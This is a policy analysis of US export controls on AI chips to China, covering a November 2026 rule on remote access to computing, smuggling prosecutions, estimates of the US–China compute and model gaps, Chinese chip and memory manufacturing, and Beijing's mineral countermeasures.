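The Justice Department has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office, according to the joint statement. The alleged smuggling involved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This suggests that a seller could easily check before shipping whether the buyer has enough data center capacity to run the servers.

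Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its new rule into effect without first asking for public comments. It announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

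The main provision is the end-use control, which requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go to a data center supplying a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to customers from Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

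12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center can therefore rent out about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, before the control applies. That is enough for research and running models, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-tier country import more than twice as many H100s, 1,700 a year, without a license.

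BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this rule, an operator could split a large cluster among several buildings and stay under the limit at each one. Small rentals from unrelated operators would still fall outside the control. These rentals would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they could be enough to run a trained model.

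The control also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers, because it considers them less of a threat. But companies like Alibaba and ByteDance run recommender systems and also train large models, and the same chips can do both. The exemption's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator renting out the chips can see what customers do with them.

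The second part of the rule requires a license to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement only, so an American-owned data center in Johor still falls under the end-use control if it rents too much computing to a Chinese company. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, which matters because smugglers can change their routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

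### Is renting a chip an export?

For most of the past two decades, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. In 2009 it advised that a company providing computing power over a network is not the exporter of whatever its customer produces with it. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) interprets it as placing rented computing outside the regulations. The reasoning was that the chip stays where it is and the customer never receives any controlled hardware, software or technology.

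The November rule largely works around that position by requiring a license to ship chips to a data center that will rent them out, rather than for the rental itself. This requirement is on fairly firm legal ground because BIS has long controlled exports by end use. BIS's claim over chips already in place is weaker, because no chips move when an operator in Johor signs a new tenant. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

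Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS require licenses when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the Commerce Secretary finds a serious security risk. Unlike the November rule, it would apply to chips inside the United States. BIS would decide which items and customers to cover, so the bill's effect would depend on later regulations.

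Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for it by claiming that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. A company challenging the November rule in court could now quote that claim.

Supporters of the bill argue that a chip matters only for its computing power, and that a developer who rents gets the same model as one who buys. They are right if the aim is to deny Chinese developers computing power. For other aims, renting has advantages over smuggling, because the operator can cut off the customer, officials can inspect the building, and the United States can threaten to withdraw access. Tight limits on renting may also push Chinese developers toward smugglers or Huawei.

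But these advantages exist only if somebody checks who the customers are and what they are doing, and data centers had little legal reason to do so before November. IST expects that restricting remote access would require identity checks on customers and turn export control into continuous supervision of how people use chips. The think tank also warns that such restrictions could harm American competitiveness and innovation.

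### The first weeks

The rule seems to have disrupted trade in Southeast Asia almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. These reports cover about two weeks, and companies may have been waiting to see how BIS would handle license applications. Some of the delayed orders surely belong to buyers without ties to China.

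Industry has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as the main points to contest, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from what they provide to everyone else. In his Senate statement, Huang objected more broadly that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone, though Nvidia has developed software to help detect it.

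Chinese customs records should offer an early test of the rule. If the rule works, they should show far fewer expensive servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2027, without a matching rise in shipments through countries that BIS left off the list.

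## How far have the chip controls held back Chinese AI?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best models that Chinese companies release trail the best American ones by only about three to nine months. Defenders of the chip controls tend to cite the computing gap, while critics cite the model gap. The controls have almost certainly widened the computing gap. They have probably also set Chinese models back by months, but that effect is much harder to measure because developers can make up for missing chips with better methods, rented computing and copying.

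### The computing gap

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it underrates the H20 for running trained models, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the servers below can use. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with heavy cooling, three of which seemed to be running, and estimated the combined capacity of all four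 at 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would have filled those buildings, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true share could easily be half or nearly double that, because the 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects that campus to reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger should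 grow more slowly, to 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

The size of the biggest site matters for training a single large model, but it is a poor guide to a country's total. ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is:

| How Chinese companies get the computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
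| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Purchases from Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers. A separate estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need, was almost the same. But the smuggling and rental figures come from simulations with many guessed inputs, and they change easily. News of a single smuggling case raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

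Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The Chinese share understates what Chinese developers can use, because Epoch AI assigns chips to countries by location, so a server that a Beijing company rents in Malaysia does not count as Chinese. Other estimates are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

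### The model gap

The usual way to measure the model gap is to count the days between the best open-weight model and the first closed model that scored as well on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method and puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Kimi had come close to the top when it launched in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

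Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index. The gap also depends on the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), also by Epoch AI, measured a longer lag in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better measure of general ability.

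These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling access to it, while a Chinese company releases its equivalent as soon as it is ready. If the Chinese release comes three months after the American one, the real gap is six months. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, but outsiders can rarely tell how much stronger.

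An open-weight model's lag is also an imperfect measure of the effect of chip controls. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, so its lag must have other causes, such as weaker methods or a decision to use its computing power elsewhere. Those causes could also contribute to Chinese companies' lag.

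The record so far is too noisy to show whether the gap widens when officials tighten the controls and narrows when they loosen them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was almost ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterward. A single release, or a different choice of tests, can evidently change the measured gap more than a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule would be likely to in a year.

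### How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

Suppose an American lab trains a new model today and a Chinese lab has a tenth as much computing power. The Chinese lab cannot match the model yet. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold every year, it will be a third of today's amount after one year and a ninth after two. Soon after that it will be a tenth, and the Chinese lab can train an equivalent model. In general:

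lag in years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the shortfall is the American lab's computing power divided by the Chinese lab's. For a tenfold shortfall and a threefold yearly gain, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.10 = 2.1 years. With a thirteenfold gain, it is 2.30 ÷ 2.56 = 0.9 years.

| Shortfall | Lag at a threefold yearly gain | Lag at a thirteenfold yearly gain |
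|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 7 times | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 14 times | 2.4 years | 1.0 years |

The threefold rate is more appropriate for training. It is close to an Epoch AI estimate, cited in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. The estimate's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months would put the lag for a tenfold shortfall between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

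The thirteenfold rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen. It measures the price of using models, not of training them. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits, and when developers train small models to imitate large ones. The 0.9 years is therefore closer to how long a Chinese company would need to afford to *run* models of a given quality for its customers.

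Both calculations assume that the Chinese lab never gets more chips. If its computing power also doubled every year, a threefold efficiency gain would become a sixfold total gain, and the lag for a tenfold shortfall would drop from 2.1 years to 1.3.

Even so, the formula predicts a longer delay than anyone has measured. At the threefold rate, a sevenfold shortfall in computing power should put Chinese models almost two years behind, but estimates of the actual lag are mostly under ten months. Under the same formula, a lag of 93 days would correspond to a shortfall of only about 1.3 times, with the Chinese lab having about three quarters of its American rival's computing power.

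Part of the explanation is that models are trained by individual companies, which divide their chips among training, experiments and customers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI had only 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. A company with few customers can put a larger share of its chips into one training run and fall less far behind than one would expect from the totals. A follower also needs less computing power because it knows that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader got it, so it can skip many of the failed experiments. Training on the leader's outputs (distillation) saves still more.

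Gains in efficiency help American labs as well as Chinese ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford to build a model of a given quality, from a performance effect, where every developer can build a better model with the chips it already has. A method that lets a Chinese lab reproduce last year's best American model on a tenth of the chips also lets the American lab train a better model on all of its chips. Rapid progress in efficiency therefore doesn't by itself close the gap between Chinese and American labs, as long as the shortfall in chips stays the same, but it does shorten the time before any particular ability spreads.

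For some dangers, the delay matters more than who leads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. An attacker doesn't need the best model to do this. The controls can still give software companies some extra months to repair their products, but they cannot keep this ability from China permanently.

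### Does a small gap mean the controls failed?

If Chinese companies had built models this good using only the chips that BIS meant them to have, critics would be right that the controls have failed. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models. Kimi may be an example, given Moonshot's disputed server rentals.

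Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total for China. By the formula, losing half its computing power would set a developer back by ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or nearly eight months, at the threefold rate, and by about three months at the thirteenfold rate. Adding these delays to today's three-month gap suggests that fully enforced controls on both smuggling and renting would have left Chinese models 6 to 11 months behind.

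Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a similar number, reporting that tighter limits on chips and distillation could extend the lag to nine months. The agreement is only weak support for either figure, because the formula has already overestimated the current gap and Chinese companies would replace some of the chips they lost.

Critics reasonably reply that a fair test of the controls has to include smuggling, because every real control leaks. If defenders can blame leaks for every strong Chinese model, no result could count against the policy. The critics are largely right about smuggling. The United States has never had an export control on a valuable civilian product that nobody evaded, and officials should have expected large-scale evasion.

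BIS did not restrict the renting of computing until November 2026, so most of what Chinese companies rented came through a gap in the rules, not a failure to enforce them. The same is true of the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia sold to China legally. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames officials for taking months to act on warnings about such chips, and summarizes the record as "too little, too late". That criticism is consistent with the view that better rules would have worked, but the controls of 2022 to 2026 cannot be credited with a delay that better rules might have caused.

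#### Would China have bought the chips?

China might have had much less computing power than the United States even without controls, because its companies spend less. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings concludes that Chinese labs, particularly startups, are short of both chips and capital.

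The shortages of chips and money are hard to separate. If a company cannot legally buy the best chips, it has less reason to raise money for them and investors have less reason to provide it. Low spending could therefore partly result from the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by TIME. But DeepSeek is an unusual startup, and other Chinese labs may well be short of money.

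IFP, an American think tank that supports the controls, points out that China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States and the same access to public internet data. If China has enough power and data, chips are a more likely cause of its difficulties. IFP concludes that the controls have limited China's ability to train and deploy leading models at scale. Capital or management could also be causes, but IFP's argument makes the controls a more plausible explanation for the computing gap than for the three-month lag in models.

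Defenders of the controls have also estimated what unrestricted sales would do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the sale of three million H200s to China in 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so together they would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies have. China could not make that much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, because Huawei produces an estimated 25 times less computing power than Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

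IFP calculates that unrestricted H200 sales would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. In the lag formula, at the threefold rate, those ratios correspond to Chinese lags of 2 and 21 months. The result depends mainly on how many chips China wants, but also on how quickly developers adopt 4-bit numbers.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s in the year or so when they could, and about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They would surely have bought more and better chips if the United States had allowed it, so the controls probably reduced China's supply a good deal in their first years. Their effect in 2026 is less certain, because by then Beijing was itself limiting purchases of the H200 to protect Huawei.

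The main long-term objection to the controls, made by Liu and Lee (2026) in *Strategic Stalemates*, is that they often unintentionally encourage Chinese research and self-reliance, which makes their long-term effectiveness questionable. This could be true even if the controls have caused a real delay so far. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies already get about a third of their computing power from domestic chips. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the objection holds only if the controls sped up that industry more than they slowed it by limiting access to manufacturing equipment and memory.

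### Where the shortage hurts

Chinese developers' difficulties are some of the best evidence that the chip shortage is real. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, as one would expect if the controls were working. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations about overtaking the United States. Executives have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses disappointing products, but they also have reason to play it down to impress investors and the government.

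The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about DeepSeek's computing and Huawei's hardware. If Meituan's claim is right, a large Chinese company can already train a very large model without Nvidia, though it would need many more chips to offer that model to hundreds of millions of people.

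RAND argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one run by postponing other work, renting abroad or buying from smugglers. It cannot so easily get enough to serve its customers every day or to run the thousands of smaller experiments that lead to the next model. Tests of model quality don't measure these shortages, so a company that can serve a million people may get the same score as one that can serve a billion.

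Revenue is an unreliable measure of Chinese firms' capacity to serve users. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's collection. However, prices are lower in China, and many Chinese companies give their models away, so the gap reflects much more than a lack of chips.

Open-weight releases also let Chinese companies reach users without having the chips themselves. A foreign cloud company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's models generated most of their text on Western hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. The chip shortage limits what Chinese companies can sell from their own servers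 more than it limits how many people abroad use their models.

The gap in computing power may matter most inside the labs. Parrack argues that more computing power increasingly means more researchers, because AI systems can do more of the research. A country with nine times the chips could run many more AI researchers and test more ideas in parallel. It could also put more AI workers into its economy and, if needed, its military. On this view, the controls become more valuable as AI improves, even if the gap between released models stays at three months.

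That advantage depends on how each country divides its chips. American companies compete with one another and duplicate much of each other's work. AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China pools much of its computing power in a single national project, which could then rival any one American lab. Chinese companies outside the project would have even fewer chips for their customers and their own research.

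## How have China and US allies responded?

China has responded to the chip controls by building up its own chip industry, even turning away American chips it could legally buy, and by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The allies that make the key chipmaking machines and memory have mostly followed the United States, but their laws are narrower, and following has hurt some of them.

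### What can Chinese factories make?

Chinese companies can design AI processors and have long experience with packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Their main difficulties are manufacturing the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

For the processor, the obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most precise machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never delivered one to China. SMIC therefore relies on older machines and multipatterning, which forms a layer's pattern in several steps. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's densest mass-produced process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese EUV machine until after 2030.

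SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger piece of silicon (a die) is more likely to contain one. If yield is the share of dies that work, then:

yield of a large die = (yield of a small die) ^ (large area ÷ small area)

Huawei probably used smaller dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, because a larger share of them work. They measure about 400 square millimeters, compared with about 665 for those in the Ascend 910C. If 70 percent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work, a figure Epoch AI uses for illustration, then on the same production line 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's would work, but only 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's. The 950 counts as only about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, though it supports shorter number formats that the older chip doesn't.

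SMIC is also slow, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three at Taiwan's TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. It can process about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month (Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), but only a small part of that capacity is for advanced chips, and Chinese designers compete for it. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that this competition could keep Cambricon, a Huawei rival, from tripling its output in 2026 as planned.

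Memory is currently an even tighter limit. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent type, by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked. About 70 percent work at South Korea's SK Hynix, so CXMT has to make roughly two to four times as many chips to get the same number of good ones. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) attributes these yields to anonymous sources. It also reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies had raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

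Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. It worked this out from the memory Huawei could get. The last column below multiplies each number by the chip's speed relative to an H100:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
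| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **870,000** |

Epoch AI's own total, from unrounded figures, is 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, and at most 6 percent if every uncertainty falls in Huawei's favor. The figure for smuggled memory is speculative, and the one for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) points out that, as of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it had not named. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM, its output would be about 14 percent lower.

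Huawei's recent progress has also relied heavily on foreign parts. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Huawei got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

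The bottleneck should then start to shift from memory to processors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but to get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei's processors will be falling further behind, which will offset much of its gain in memory.

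#### Running models and training them

Huawei's chips are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, however, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It's hard to know how much traffic that is, but serving real customers is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. Using Ascend chips to serve users also frees Nvidia chips for training.

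### Why is China turning away the H200?

American licensing has not been the main obstacle to H200 sales, since the United States was still adding licensed Chinese buyers in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, China began to let chips in, one import license at a time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Measured in H100 equivalents, that stock is about two thirds of everything Huawei will make this year.

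Protecting Huawei from imported H200s makes more sense as a long-term plan than as a way to defend its current sales, which is the usual explanation for Beijing's policy. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and has been raising its prices, so it would probably lose few sales to H200s this year. But Nvidia's software is good partly because leading labs have spent years finding its faults, and Huawei's will improve faster if Chinese labs have to use it.

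Beijing may also be bargaining. Chinese officials had pressed for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after the H20 deal, and they could be refusing the H200 to get HBM or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Security is a weaker explanation for the refusal. Officials have raised security concerns about Nvidia chips, but they let some H200s in, and Chinese companies rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad.

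The Reuters story attributes the policy to reluctance to rely more on American technology. This is the most convincing explanation, since the United States had stopped H20 sales overnight with a letter in April 2025. It soon gained further support on November 17, when Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Jensen Huang's forced departure, said that the company would stop selling H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). A Chinese company that had planned its next two years around the chip would have been unable to buy more from Nvidia.

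### Did the controls cause China's push for self-reliance?

China's policy of building up its own chip industry predates the US controls. China set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, the year before the United States put the company on the Entity List and four years before the AI chip rules.

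The controls arguably changed what Chinese *companies* wanted. While a private firm could buy Nvidia's chips, it had little reason to buy worse ones for the sake of national policy, but now it may have no choice. The November 2026 rule also tightened the requirements for foreign factories that make or package chips, and several Chinese designers responded by stressing their domestic suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) quotes Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame to this effect. The companies had an obvious reason to reassure investors, since shares in Biren and Iluvatar fell after BIS announced the rule and hit their lowest levels since listing on November 25. Moving orders to SMIC also increases demand for its advanced production lines without giving it the machines to expand them.

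The H200 is the nearest thing to a test of whether the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. The United States loosened its controls on the chip, and China kept pushing its companies toward domestic chips anyway. But three years of controls may already have taught Beijing not to trust American supply. The controls probably did not start the drive for self-reliance but did bring private companies into it. They have also withheld the equipment and memory those companies need, and so far that effect looks much larger. China's leading chip firm produces less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia, and much of that output uses foreign memory.

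### Minerals and the Affiliates Rule

China has its own chokepoints. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which are used in radar, fast chips and infrared optics.

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States restricted HBM exports, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it required licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. That month it also barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to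 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The biggest exchange began on September 30, 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company that listed entities own at least half of, alone or together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm was covered. This closed a real gap, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary with a different name. (It would not have caught Honor, which Huawei sold outright.)

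Nine days after the Affiliates Rule, China announced its broadest mineral controls so far. The new controls added five rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. They also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Nine days is little time to draft such elaborate controls, so officials had probably prepared them earlier and used the Affiliates Rule as the occasion to announce them.

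Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. The US notice, in the Federal Register (2025), doesn't mention minerals or give any other reason for the suspension. It estimates that the suspension would reduce license applications to BIS by 245. That is under 1 percent of the agency's yearly total, but the estimate excludes sales that exporters would have dropped without applying.

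The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but BIS extended its suspension to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)), and China extended its own suspension to the same date. The announcements followed a video call between trade officials on November 6 (Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026)), but BIS had filed its notice the day before the call, so the two sides had probably already settled the terms. China separately extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to January 27. American military users still can't buy those metals, and the April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths remains in force.

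This was a poor deal for the United States, which gave up a useful enforcement tool to regain mineral supplies it had a month earlier. It had made a similar trade that summer, when it lifted restrictions on chip-design software. Beijing therefore has good reason to conclude that mineral controls work.

The threat of mineral shortages has not worked against every US restriction. BIS issued its remote access rule on November 16, a week after both governments extended the truce. China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day, but on November 24 it still announced the longer suspension of the gallium ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher calling this a sign of goodwill. So far the threat has protected the subsidiaries of listed companies better than it has protected Chinese access to AI chips, but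 Beijing may be saving its response for the January talks.

### What do the allies control?

Four allied governments have jurisdiction over the companies that matter most:

| | Chokepoint | Main controls | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | no EUV sales to China, and licenses for its better older machines since 2023 | machines for bonding chips together |
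| Japan | Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers | licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | some etching, grinding and cutting tools |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, with 83 percent of HBM revenue | the American HBM rule, which covers both companies | memory that middlemen resell |
| Taiwan | TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker | licenses for sales to Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | orders placed through other companies |

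The Dutch and Japanese rules followed a January 2023 agreement with the United States. The three governments never published its text. Both countries rely on national control lists because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Unlike members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control body, these governments cannot veto one another's sales.

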